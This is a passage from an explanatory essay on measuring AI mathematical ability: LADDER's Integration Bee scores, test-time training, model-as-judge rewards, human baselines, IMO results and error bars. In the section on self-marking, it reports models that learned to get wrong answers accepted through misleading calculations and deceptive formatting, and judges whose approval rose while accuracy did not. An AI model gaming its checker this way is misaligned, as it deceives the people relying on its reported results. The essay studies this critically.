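A symbolic checker, like the one Lai and colleagues used, uses no random points or numerical tolerance. If it can show that the answer's derivative equals the original function, the answer is right. Otherwise, either the answer is wrong or the software has not found the right simplification. No program can always resolve this uncertainty, because Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no procedure can decide, for every expression built from a short list of ordinary functions, whether it equals zero. The software also needs the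 domain as an input. Unless x is specified to be at least 1, it should not accept the factored answer to question 5.

Simonds and Yoshiyama chose numerical checking partly because it would also work on problems that no symbolic solver can handle. They admit that the method may not be fully accurate, and report that they compared the final Integration Bee results with MIT's official solutions.

Programs that compare answers with official solutions can also make mistakes. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin audited four widely used answer checkers by rewriting answers without changing their mathematical meaning, so any rejection had to be an error. Over 307,420 verdicts, the checkers differed greatly in how many equivalent answers they accepted, and two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of pairs. Changing a setting in the marking program can therefore change a model's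 score.

### Training on the test question

After LADDER, Simonds and Yoshiyama returned to the 2025 questions that the model had failed. For each question, the model generated about 800 variants, again in a tree of two levels, and trained on them for 100 steps. They then reset the model to its earlier state before the next question, so training for one question could not help with another. They call this method Test-Time Reinforcement Learning. It is a form of test-time training, in which a model trains further on material derived from a test question before answering it.

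The paper first describes a method in which the model trains on the variants and then answers the test question. The experiment used a more generous rule, which counted a question as solved if a correct answer appeared at any point during the 100 steps. Under this rule the model solved three or four more questions, and its score rose to 90%.

That makes the 90% a kind of pass@k score, which counts a question as solved if any attempt succeeds. Only failed questions went through the extra training, so it couldn't lower the model's score. A contestant in the same position would keep every correct answer, learn which ones were wrong, and keep practising and resubmitting those until a marker accepted them. The 80% for o1 came from single attempts without a marker. Simonds and Yoshiyama concede that o1 had no numerical checker, and call the comparison "a general baseline rather than a strict head-to-head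 evaluation". In the abstract, they nevertheless say that the small model surpasses o1.

The same model's pass@100 of 80% is a better comparison. Without extra training, the model solved 16 questions when given a hundred attempts at each, and the test-time stage brought the total to 18. So the practice accounts for about two questions, and the rest of the rise from 73% could have come from repeated attempts alone. Even this comparison is uncertain, because the paper does not report how many times the model attempted the test question at each training step.

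Some evidence suggests that the practice was useful. The model solved questions at this stage in 3 to 30 steps, so it did not need all 100. The original Qwen model solved none of these questions when Simonds and Yoshiyama gave it the same test-time training without LADDER first. The 800 variants apparently helped only a model that had already learned a good deal about integrals of this kind.

### The two questions it never solved

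According to the second version of the paper, five questions remained unsolved after all the training. The third version puts the number at two, which must be right if the score was 90%, because 90% of 20 questions is 18. The figure of five may be left over from the stage before test-time training, when the model was missing between five and six questions per run.

One of the two, question 12 on the 2025 paper, is an endless nest of roots. The integrand is the cube root of x times the fourth root of x times the fifth root of x, and so on, with each root inside the one before. The first x is only under the cube root, so it contributes 1/3 to the exponent. The next is under both the cube root and the fourth root and contributes 1/(3·4), and the one after that contributes 1/(3·4·5). The total exponent is

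1/3 + 1/(3·4) + 1/(3·4·5) + … = 2(1/3! + 1/4! + 1/5! + …).

Since e = 1 + 1 + 1/2! + 1/3! + 1/4! + …, the series in brackets equals e − 5/2, and the exponent is 2e − 5, or about 0.4366. The nested expression is therefore x^(2e−5), and its integral is x^(2e−4)/(2e−4).

This question also shows a weakness of the 1% tolerance. A model that stopped after three roots would get the exponent 1/3 + 1/12 + 1/60 = 13/30, or about 0.4333, and would give the wrong answer (30/43)·x^(43/30). On every short interval of positive x up to 10, that answer is within 1% of the correct one, so a numerical checker would accept it there, and only a comparison with the official solution would catch the mistake.

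The other, question 13, is the integral of

e^(2x)(x² + x) / ((xe^x)⁴ + 1).

It looks worse than it is. Let u = xe^x, so that du = (x + 1)e^x dx. The numerator is xe^x times (x + 1)e^x, which means that the integral becomes that of u/(u⁴ + 1). Since u is half the derivative of u², the answer is

½ arctan(u²) = ½ arctan(x²e^(2x)).

Simonds and Yoshiyama describe these as among the most complex questions on the paper and very difficult for an undergraduate, but neither involves much calculation. Question 13 takes two lines once the contestant sees xe^x in the numerator as well as the denominator, and question 12 needs only a series that many contestants know. The difficulty is spotting the idea, as with question 17 on the 2026 paper. Simpler variants may not help much with that, because changing the integral can easily destroy the pattern that makes it solvable. If x² + x becomes x² in question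 13, for example, the substitution no longer works. Simonds and Yoshiyama noticed a similar weakness in Llama, which had learned individual techniques but struggled with unusual substitutions and with integrals that needed several techniques.

### Preparation or leakage

Whether test-time training is cheating depends on what the score is supposed to measure. The usual definition of contamination, taken literally, covers it, because the model trains on close copies of the test question. Some of the 800 variants were meant to be as hard as the original and may well have been near-duplicates of it.

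Contamination is normally harmful because a leaked answer gives a model information that it could not have worked out from the question. In LADDER, however, the variants come from the question and the model's own knowledge, and the rewards come from a program that calculates areas. Anyone with the question and a computer could produce the same material. Trying a simpler version of a hard problem is also standard advice to students, and nobody would object to a contestant who did so on scrap paper.

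The model received extra training only on questions it had failed, and the paper does not specify whether the numerical checker or MIT's answer sheet identified them. The checker needs only the question. If the answer sheet was used, the procedure gave the model outside information about which of its answers were wrong, which would be very valuable to a contestant.

Test-time training suits some other benchmarks better than the Integration Bee. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* applied it to ARC, a set of visual puzzles that each come with a few solved examples of a hidden rule. Accuracy rose up to sixfold over models with only ordinary fine-tuning. Solvers are meant to learn the rule from those examples, so training on them uses material that the test itself supplies, whereas an Integration Bee question comes with no examples. Prior training on similar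 tasks was also crucial in the ARC experiments, which is consistent with the failure of test-time training on Qwen without LADDER.

The test-time stage is therefore best regarded as a legitimate way to solve an integral, since a correct answer is just as good if it takes hours of practice. It is a poor way to sit an exam, however, if the score is supposed to show what the model could do on a question it had just seen. The relevant figure for that purpose is 73%.

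### Letting a model mark its own practice

A numerical checker works for integrals, but many subjects have nothing comparable. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, published two months after LADDER, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) replaced the checker with a language model acting as a judge. In the first version of the paper, the judge receives the question and the final answer from the model being trained, but no official solution, and classifies the answer as correct or incorrect. They again used 9,000 variants for training and the 2025 qualifier for testing. They marked the test answers by hand, because a program would have rejected mathematically correct answers with faulty notation.

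In one experiment, Qwen 2.5 7B, without DeepSeek's extra training, wrote the practice problems, solved them and judged the solutions. It scored 43% on the qualifier, which the paper describes as an 8% improvement over the untrained model and as surpassing GPT-4o's 42%. That lead is one percentage point, or a fifth of a question.

In another experiment, GPT-4o judged the same DeepSeek-trained version of Qwen that LADDER had used. Qwen's score rose from 50% to 67%, compared with 73% when the numerical checker gave the rewards, and it was still improving when the researchers stopped because of the cost. GPT-4o was worse at the qualifier than the model it was judging, but training on its verdicts still produced most of the improvement that LADDER had achieved.

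This seems to conflict with Gregg's experiment, in which none of the models could mark Integration Bee answers reliably without the official solutions. But a judge can be useful for training without being reliable enough to set a score. Suppose that it accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of right ones. If the model answers correctly with probability p, its average reward is

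p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − b).

As long as a + b is less than 1, solving more problems earns more reward. On a set of simpler integrals, Simonds and colleagues measured both error rates at about 10%, so the average reward was roughly 0.1 + 0.8p and still rose steeply with accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku, which accepted about 98% of the wrong answers in Gregg's experiment, would have given almost the same reward however many problems the model solved.

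The formula assumes the error rates stay the same, but training tends to change them. If a certain kind of wrong answer easily fools the judge, the model earns rewards for it and produces more of it. Simonds and colleagues saw this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They tried four prompts for a Qwen judge. With three of them, the model learned to get wrong answers accepted by using misleading calculations and deceptive formatting. With the fourth, most explicit prompt, it improved by about 20%, as it did with a formal checker. GPT-4o was much harder to fool as a judge.

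Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a more extreme case. The study trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, using judgments made without official solutions. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy, checked separately against the correct answers, stayed at 20%. The Integration Bee scores of 43% and 67% do not have this problem, because people marked the final answers, but they may still depend on when training stopped. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that training a model on its own rewards can improve performance at first, but that performance can collapse suddenly and completely if training goes on too long.

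Simonds and colleagues kept the judge unchanged throughout, and think its limits probably explain why the self-judged model stopped improving at 43%. They suggest training the judge and solver together. The judge would need to be trained specifically to check solutions, since *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to solve problems does not make it correspondingly better at checking its own solutions.

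Integration also suits self-judging unusually well, because a judge that can't integrate a function may still be able to differentiate the proposed answer. AIME answers can't be checked this way. *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source* tested a small Qwen model on 51 AIME problems from 2018 to 2023, each of which the model had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. It met none of the preregistered criteria for judging it better at recognising valid reasoning than at producing it.

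## Comparing models with human contestants

LADDER's 73% looked impressive partly because Simonds and Yoshiyama compared it with human scores. According to *LADDER*, most participants in the MIT qualifier score between 3 and 6 out of 20, and 7 to 12 is a strong score. By that standard, every model in the paper beat a typical contestant, even Claude 3.5 with 32%. The paper gives no source for the human figures, and they are very hard to reconcile with the results of the 2025 exam.

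### The average entrant in 2025

The Tech reports that the 53 entrants averaged 11.37 out of 20, the qualifying score was 14, and three people had perfect scores.

Could most of them still have scored 6 or less? "Most" of 53 means at least 27. Suppose that exactly 27 scored 6, and that everyone else did as well as the newspaper's other figures allow. Then three people scored 20, twelve of the other qualifiers scored 19 and the last qualifier scored 14, while the remaining ten also scored 14 and lost a tie-break. The total is

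27 × 6 + 3 × 20 + 12 × 19 + 11 × 14 = 604,

an average of 11.40, which is barely above the real one. The two accounts are therefore compatible only if the scores followed almost exactly this pattern, with nobody at all between 7 and 13. LADDER's range may come from another year or another contest, but no comparable statistics for other years of the MIT qualifier seem to be public. In any case, the people to compare with a model's score on the 2025 paper are those who sat the 2025 paper.

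The LADDER paper gives the correct cutoff of 14 questions in one place and 73%, which would be 14.6 questions, in another. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of questions and adds the newspaper's figures.

| Contestant or model | Right answers out of 20 | Difference from the average entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Three best entrants | 20 | +8.6 |
| Qwen after LADDER and test-time training | 18 | +6.6 |
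| o1 | 16 | +4.6 |
| Qwen after LADDER | 14.6 | +3.2 |
| Cutoff for the bee | 14 | +2.6 |
| Average entrant | 11.4 | 0 |
| Qwen before LADDER | 10 | −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.4 | −3.0 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6.4 | −5.0 |

GPT-4o scored three questions below the average contestant, although LADDER's baseline puts it well above a typical one. Qwen started slightly below the average and finished just above the cutoff, which is still a large improvement and arguably easier to appreciate than a lead over people who supposedly miss three quarters of the questions. Even with extra training on the questions it had failed, Qwen finished two questions behind the three best contestants.

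An average of 14.6 doesn't guarantee a place in the bee, either. Three runs with 16, 15 and 13 right answers would produce that average, and the run with 13 would have missed the cutoff. The cutoff is the score of the sixteenth-best entrant, so it depends on who enters and isn't a fixed standard of ability.

### Entrants, clocks and tools

Only MIT students may enter the Integration Bee, and few do. Karthik Vedula, the 2025 winner, had competed in integration bees since high school, including one that the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament runs. His opponent in the final, Brian Liu, had won the year before. The average entrant is presumably far better at integrals than the average MIT student, and most adults would struggle to answer a single question. Claude 3.5's six or so right answers are therefore probably enough to show that it integrates better than most people. These 53 students are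 a suitable group for judging whether a model is as good as a keen contestant, and Claude 3.5 is clearly worse than they are.

The time limit matters for a different claim, that the higher scorer knows more about integration. Contestants have 20 minutes for 20 questions, and any they don't reach count as wrong. An entrant who reached 13 questions and got 90% of them right would have an expected score of 11.7, the same as a model that attempted all 20 and got 58.5% right. With another ten minutes, the entrant would probably score higher than the model, which has already tried every question. The average of 11.37 therefore measures what these students can do in 20 minutes. The qualifying round of the Columbia Integration Bee allows an hour for just over 20 integrals, and students of the same ability would probably set a higher human baseline on the same questions under those rules.

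LADDER does not report how long the models took. Their times would matter to the claim that a model could have won a place in the bee, but not to someone who just wants an integral solved.

Only the 73% is comparable with an entrant's score, because tools and repeated attempts affect almost any comparison with a contestant.

Vedula and the model both practised on old papers, so preparation matters less to the comparison than one might expect. The comparison can show which of them performs better on exam day, but not which learns more from a given amount of practice, because the model had 9,000 practice problems, far more than most students would attempt.

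### The top 1% on the AIME and HMMT

The 2025 qualifier has an unusually complete human baseline for such a small contest, but larger contests allow a comparison with the very best entrants. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on contests held that year and reported that the top 1% of human participants scored 84.4% on the AIME and 66.8% on HMMT. GPT-5 scored 95.0% on the AIME and 88.3% on HMMT, and xAI's Grok 4 scored 90.8% and 92.5%.

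The paper does not explain how its authors got the human figures. "Top 1%" could mean the lowest score in that group, which a model must beat to be better than 99% of entrants, or the group's average, which is higher. On the AIME, 84.4% is about 12.7 out of 15. Nobody can score that, so it must be some kind of average. It may be an average over the contest's two versions, though students normally take only one and the models took both. The anonymous essay *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* gives a figure of about 7,000 AIME qualifiers a year, so the top 1% would be around 70 students.

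Balunovic and colleagues write that their best models "vastly outperform" this group. That is a fair description of the HMMT results, where GPT-5 leads by more than six questions out of 30. On the AIME the lead is only about a question and a half out of 15, but even a perfect score would have been less than two and a half questions ahead. HMMT also gives contestants about five minutes per problem, compared with twelve on the AIME, which may explain some of the models' larger lead there.

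A more serious problem is that GPT-5 and Grok 4 came out months after the February contests, so their developers could have trained them on the problems. o3-mini does not have this problem, because OpenAI released it on 31 January 2025, before either contest. At its high-effort setting, it scored 86.7% on the AIME and 67.5% on HMMT, almost exactly level with the top 1%. This result is less impressive than GPT-5's, but it is better evidence that a model could match very strong students on new problems with short answers.

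The models' scores are otherwise suitable for the comparison. Each model answered each problem four times without running code, and its score is the average, which reduces the effect of luck.

### Paying people to sit a benchmark

A human baseline taken from an existing contest depends on that contest's entrants and rules. Researchers can instead recruit people to set a baseline, as the research organisation Epoch AI did for FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition*, participants met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in March 2025 and had four and a half hours. Each was guaranteed $150, and the best could win more from a $10,000 prize pool.

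This gives the organisers control over the time, the problems and the people, but the result is still hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that most teams scored between 13% and 26%, with an average of 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini, at medium effort, solved around 22%, so it beat the average team but lost to the best one. If a problem counts as solved by humans whenever any team solved it, the human score rises above the model's. That would be a human version of pass@k, and Epoch AI acknowledges that "human baseline" is ambiguous.

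The comparison also uses the percentage of problems solved, whereas the teams were competing for points. They earned two points for an advanced problem, one for a general problem, and an extra point for each field in which they solved at least one problem. A team that wanted the $1,000 first prize might sensibly skip an easy general problem to spend longer on an advanced one. Its percentage would then be lower than if it had tried to solve as many problems as possible.

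### The gold medals of 2025

The most publicized comparisons between models and people have come from the IMO. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had earned 35 of the 42 points on that year's problems, enough for a gold medal. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad* reports that 67 of the 630 human contestants won gold, and Dawn (2025) adds that five had perfect scores.

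OpenAI did not officially enter the IMO. Its researcher Alexander Wei described the test conditions in an announcement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduces. The model worked from the official problem statements in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently. OpenAI published the proofs, so other mathematicians could check them.

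Google DeepMind took part officially, and the IMO coordinators who mark the students' work also marked its model's proofs. The model wrote them in ordinary language within the official time limit. According to the company's description, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the model could explore several solutions in parallel, had access to a selected collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and was given some general hints on approaching IMO problems in its instructions. Students prepare with similar material but can't bring notes into the exam.

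The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google DeepMind's 35 points and praised the clarity of its proofs, but said the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing power a company had used and whether people had been involved. The organisers confirmed that the proofs were correct, but not that the model had worked under the same conditions as the students. They confirmed nothing about OpenAI's model.

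Willison's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* quotes a reply in which OpenAI's Noam Brown explained why the company had not entered. Brown wrote that the IMO had invited OpenAI to a version of the contest with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets software check them. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and Brown wrote that nobody had offered it a version of the contest in that form. OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagreed about when to announce results. The Express Tribune reports that the IMO had asked participating companies to publish on 28 July. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July and Google DeepMind two days later. Brown wrote that an IMO board member had asked only that OpenAI wait until after the award ceremony, which it did. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that his company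 had waited for official marking and permission.

### Tao's warning

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medallist, responded to the excitement with a thought experiment on Mastodon. Scientific American was among the publications that covered it, in *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. At the IMO, six students from each country work alone for four and a half hours a day with pen and paper. Tao imagined relaxing these rules one by one. The students might get several days for each problem, or their team leader might rewrite the questions in a more convenient form. They might use calculators, textbooks and the internet, work as a group, or receive hints from the leader when they got stuck. Finally, the leader might submit only the best of the six solutions and, if none was good enough, withdraw without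 disclosing that the team had taken part.

A team that would not win even a bronze medal under normal rules might win gold under some of these conditions. A headline would report the same gold medal, even though the students were no better at mathematics. Tao did not single out any company. He argued that the apparent ability of an AI system can vary enormously with its resources and with how its results are reported, so comparisons between models, or between models and students, need conditions fixed in advance.

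The effect of pooling answers alone can be very large. Suppose that a student has an even chance of solving each of the six problems. The expected score is three problems, or 21 points. If six such students work separately and submit the best solution to each problem, the chance that at least one of them solves a given problem is

1 − (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.984,

and the expected score rises to about 41 points. Real students tend to fail on the same problems, so the gain would be smaller, and the group would also have to recognise the correct solution. Scientific American makes the same comparison with models that generate many solutions and select one.

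The analogy is a fair warning about effort, but working in parallel isn't cheating the way resubmitting until a marker accepts the answer would be. A student can also try several approaches on scratch paper and hand in the one that works. If a model generates a hundred proofs and picks the right one by itself within the time limit, the complete system has solved the problem. It has probably done far more work than a student did, which matters if someone claims that the model reasons as efficiently as a person.

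The 2025 results do quite well against Tao's list. Both companies report working within the official time, with the official statements and no tools. Google DeepMind disclosed that it had given its model general hints. According to a comment on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, neither company appeared to have posted its prompts, although the solutions the commenter had read seemed complete apart from OpenAI's strange wording. The commenter also mentions that other people had solved some of the problems with the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro by adding remarks such as a suggestion to proceed by induction. Such a suggestion is help from a human, because choosing the method can be a large part of the work on an IMO problem.

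Silent withdrawal is the hardest item on the list to rule out. A company that tests its model privately can announce a success and keep quiet about a failure, so announced results overstate how often models succeed. Advance registration would prevent this. A contributor to the Lean community's online chat suggested further rules, under which the coordinators who marked the students' solutions to a problem would also mark the AI's, and the AI would itself choose which of its attempts to submit, within a length limit similar to the one people face.

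### What a medal measures

Even under ideal conditions, a gold medal would be an awkward measure of a model's ability, because the organisers set the medal boundaries each year from the contestants' scores. The gold cutoff was 29 points in 2024, when an earlier Google DeepMind system solved four problems and scored 28, and 35 points in 2025. A score of 30 would therefore have won gold in 2024 but silver in 2025. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* calls medals a "fickle metric" for this reason and because people and AI systems find different problems difficult.

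The 2025 IMO exam was also a poor test of how much the models had improved. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than any they had solved. Any model with ability between those two levels would have scored 35 points. The sixth problem was hard for people too, with only six contestants earning full marks on it.

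However, the 2025 models worked under conditions closer to the contestants'. They used ordinary language and finished within the contestants' time limit, while the 2024 system relied on formal language and needed two to three days.

### The perfect scores of 2026

A year later, two Chinese companies' systems scored 42 out of 42, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. They were Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0, a model from the social media company Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote. Only seven of the 666 contestants had full marks. Two of the seven were on the United States team, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026).

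The companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and they had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu stated that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the solutions went to the IMO's organisers for marking. These conditions address several of Tao's concerns better than OpenAI's private test did, but they don't show how much computing power the systems used. Chen (2026) notes in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0 was still a beta version and the lightest of three models in its family. This suggests that a perfect score no longer required a company's largest model.

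The Standard also reports that Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and that all four scored 42. Das ran the test outside the official process, as OpenAI did in 2025, and the article does not say who marked the proofs. Even so, several perfect scores within days of each other support Das's conclusion that the strongest systems had moved past the IMO.

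These systems scored the same as the seven best students and higher than the other 659. The tie doesn't show which of them is better, because 42 is the maximum score. A contestant who barely finished the sixth problem and a system that could have solved six much harder ones both get 42.

### Why equal marks can hide different abilities

*What AI scores*, by contrast, treats contest results as a measure of general mathematical ability. It calculates how rare it is for a person to reach each level. The United States has about 4.1 million people of each age and sends six students to the IMO, so a team member is about one in 680,000. The essay then uses the bell curve to convert that rarity to an IQ, 170 for a team member, and assigns that IQ to the first AI system that performed at the same level.

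The arithmetic is right, but rarity depends on more than ability. Most of the 4.1 million never enter a mathematics contest, and the seventh-best American misses the team however good they are. Doubling the team to twelve would make its members half as rare without changing anyone's ability. A larger problem is that inferences we make about people may not hold for machines. Experience shows that a student who does well at the IMO is usually also good at algebra, at reading a textbook and at spotting a flawed argument, but a machine can have one of these abilities without the others. Lample and Charton's network beat Mathematica on the kind of integral it was trained on, yet it could not have read the instructions on an exam paper.

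Today's language models are much broader than that, but their pattern of strengths still differs from a person's. Balunovic and colleagues tested six models on 20 recent problems from Project Euler, a website whose mathematical puzzles usually require a computer program. The models could write and run code. The table compares these results with their results on the AIME.

| Model | AIME 2025 (%) | Project Euler (%) |
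|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 55.0 |
| o4-mini | 91.7 | 43.8 |
| Grok 4 | 90.8 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90.8 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5 | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2 | 16.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was only about one AIME question behind GPT-5, but it solved less than a quarter as many of the Project Euler problems. GPT-5 was far ahead of the top 1% on the AIME, but it earned just 38% of the marks on the 2025 IMO when the same researchers had people mark its proofs.

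AIME scores predict results on similar exams. Model rankings on the AIME, HMMT and a Carnegie Mellon University contest had correlations above 0.8 with one another. But all three contests use short-answer questions, and AIME scores predict results less well on tasks less like these. A model's research is therefore better evidence of its ability to do mathematical research than its exam scores are.

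A medal also means something different for a person because people keep learning. Tao later clarified that students can become proficient in areas where they once struggled, whereas an individual model has little capacity for long-term growth. Alexander Wang, one of the two Americans with perfect scores in 2026, was competing for the fourth time. A teacher can reasonably expect a student with such a result to keep improving. The same mark for dots-note-3.0 describes one version of a model, and any improvement will probably require its developers to train another.

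## How much a paper of twenty or thirty questions can show

One more right answer adds 5 percentage points to a score on the MIT qualifier. On the AIME it adds 3.3, because researchers usually combine the contest's two yearly versions into a set of 30 problems. A little luck can therefore easily put a model ahead of a slightly better one. How much luck affects a score depends on the number of questions, the number of attempts at each, and whether the reader wants to know how well the model does on this exam or in mathematics generally.

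### The variance of a score

Luck affects a score in two ways. The model's answers vary from run to run, and the exam may happen to contain questions that suit the model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out standard formulas for both at a time when few published scores came with error bars. Miller treats the questions on an exam as a random sample from a large, imaginary pool of similar questions.

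Let p be the model's chance of solving a particular question in one attempt. If it makes K attempts, the share it solves varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/K, as with tosses of a biased coin. But p itself differs from question to question, which adds Var(p), the variance of p across the pool. Averaging over n independently drawn questions divides both parts by n, so

Var(score) = Var(p)/n + E[p(1 − p)]/(nK),

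where E means the average over the pool.

More attempts shrink only the second term, because they improve the estimate of p for each question on the paper but give no information about other questions. If three of the 20 questions happen to use a technique the model is good at, averaging over a hundred attempts won't remove their effect on the score.

The second term is enough for judging how well the model does on this paper, but judging how it would do on another paper like it requires both terms. Miller works through an example in which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(p) is 1/12 and the average of p(1 − p) is 1/6. For a 20-question paper, this gives the following 95% margins (1.96 standard deviations either way).

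| Attempts per question | Margin on this paper (points) | Margin for another paper like it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±17.9 | ±21.9 |
| 3 | ±10.3 | ±16.3 |
| 10 | ±5.7 | ±13.9 |
| 100 | ±1.8 | ±12.8 |

If a model attempts the same 20 questions a hundred times, the evaluator learns almost exactly how well it does on those questions, but learns little more about how it would do on 20 other questions than ten attempts would have shown.

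It is legitimate to ask how well a model does on one particular exam, and also to ask what its score shows about its ability on other questions. Whether a model would have won a place in the 2025 bee is a question of the first kind. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) also treats the AIME problems as fixed. It ranks models using 128 attempts at each problem, and its confidence intervals cover only the randomness in the models' answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that this is seldom enough. Treating the questions as fixed suits a driving theory test whose questions are all published, or a set of important open problems, but most people who read a benchmark score want to know about an ability that goes beyond the questions.

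Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove some of the luck. Suppose that the questions are true or false and that p is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so each p becomes either 0 or 1. The second term vanishes, but Var(p) rises from 1/12 to 1/4, and more attempts cannot reduce it.

### Intervals for 20 questions

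With one attempt per question, the two terms add up to s(1 − s)/n, where s is the expected score. The usual 95% interval is therefore the observed score plus or minus 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n), with the observed score used for s. This interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve.

Twenty results may be too few for the usual confidence interval to be reliable. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested that interval on simulated exams with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrapping, which resamples the observed results, also did badly on small sets. They do not object to the usual formula for benchmarks with thousands of questions, and Miller had also assumed a large number of questions.

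An exact interval is calculated from the probability of each number of right answers, without using a bell curve. For a model that gets 14 of 20 questions right, the exact 95% interval runs from 46% to 88%. If the model's true rate were 46%, it would get 14 or more right only about 2.5% of the time. If the rate were 88%, it would get 14 or fewer right about 2.5% of the time. The table compares this interval with the usual one and with the Wilson interval, an approximation that works much better on small samples.

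| Right answers out of 20 | Usual interval (%) | Wilson interval (%) | Exact interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 to 72 | 30 to 70 | 27 to 73 |
| 14 | 50 to 90 | 48 to 85 | 46 to 88 |
| 18 | 77 to 103 | 70 to 97 | 68 to 99 |
| 20 | 100 to 100 | 84 to 100 | 83 to 100 |

For a model with 18 right answers out of 20, the usual formula for a confidence interval includes success rates as high as 103%, and for a perfect score it shows no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian one that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, because the exact interval is somewhat wider than necessary. On a paper this short, the choice between these intervals matters much less than how wide they all are. Fourteen right answers, which won a place in the 2025 bee, are compatible with a true success rate of 50% or 85%.

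Treating the three runs behind the 73% in *LADDER* as 60 separate questions would give a margin of about 11 points. That is correct only if the model has the same chance of solving every question. If it always solves some questions and never solves the others, the second and third runs add no information, and the margin for another exam paper is about 19 points. The actual margin is somewhere between the two, and only results for each question could narrow the range.

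### Which of LADDER's comparisons survive

Two models given the same paper can be compared question by question, which removes some of the luck. Questions that both solve or both miss are no evidence about which is better. If neither is better, each question on which they differ is equally likely to favour either one.

Suppose that training gained Qwen five questions and lost it none. The chance that five differences would all point the same way, in either direction, is

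2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625.

This is the p-value of an exact paired test, and it is just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. With six questions gained and none lost, it falls to 0.031. In single attempts, a lead of fewer than six questions therefore cannot reach the threshold, however long the paper is. Six questions are 30 percentage points on the qualifier and 20 on a set of 30 AIME problems.

The next table applies the test to LADDER's scores, with each lead rounded to a whole number of questions. It assumes the most favourable case for the leader, in which the leader solved every question that the other model solved.

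| Comparison on the 2025 qualifier | Lead in questions | p-value if the leader lost none |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen over Claude 3.5 | 8 | 0.008 |
| Trained Qwen over GPT-4o | 6 | 0.031 |
| Trained Qwen over untrained Qwen | 5 | 0.0625 |
| Qwen with test-time training over o1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| o1 over trained Qwen | 1 | 1 |

Qwen's lead over Claude 3.5 would be statistically significant at the 5% level even if Qwen alone had solved ten questions and Claude alone had solved two (p = 0.039). Its lead over GPT-4o is less certain, because if Qwen alone had solved seven and GPT-4o alone had solved one, the p-value would be 0.070.

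The comparisons with o1 do not show which model is better. The 90% score came under more generous rules, but even if both scores were from ordinary first attempts, 18 against 16 would be weak evidence of a difference. Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method calculates the probability that one model is better than another. If the two scores are treated as independent, that probability is about 80% here, where 50% would mean no evidence.

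The three runs contain more information about the effect of training than the table uses. Qwen went from about 30 right answers out of 60 to 44. If the 14 extra answers came from only five questions, the p-value is 0.0625. If they came from 14 questions, each answered correctly in one more of the three runs, it is about 0.0001. The averages could therefore reflect weak or very strong evidence, and a list of results for each question would show which.

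The improvement on the 2025 paper itself is hard to attribute to luck. The two three-run averages differed by 23 points, and random variation in the answers produces a margin of at most 17 points for that difference. The trained model averaged 14.7 on this paper, with a margin of at most 2.2 questions, so it did better than the average entrant, who scored 11.4, but its true average could be on either side of the cutoff of 14.

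In LADDER's experiment, Llama went from 1 to 82 right answers on 100 test questions, a rise far too large to be due to chance. Simonds and Yoshiyama found five exact matches between the 5,000 training variants and the test questions, but even if Llama solved all five, removing them would leave 77 right answers out of 95.

### MathArena's error bars

Balunovic and colleagues publish error bars with their MathArena scores. They estimate the variance of a model's score as p̂(1 − p̂)/N, where p̂ is the score and N is the total number of answers, four for each problem. On the AIME, N is 30 × 4 = 120. GPT-5 scored 95.0% there, with a margin of 3.9 points, while models near 50% have a margin of 8.9 points.

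The derivation above shows what these margins cover. Since p̂(1 − p̂) estimates the sum of Var(p) and the average of p(1 − p), their formula amounts to

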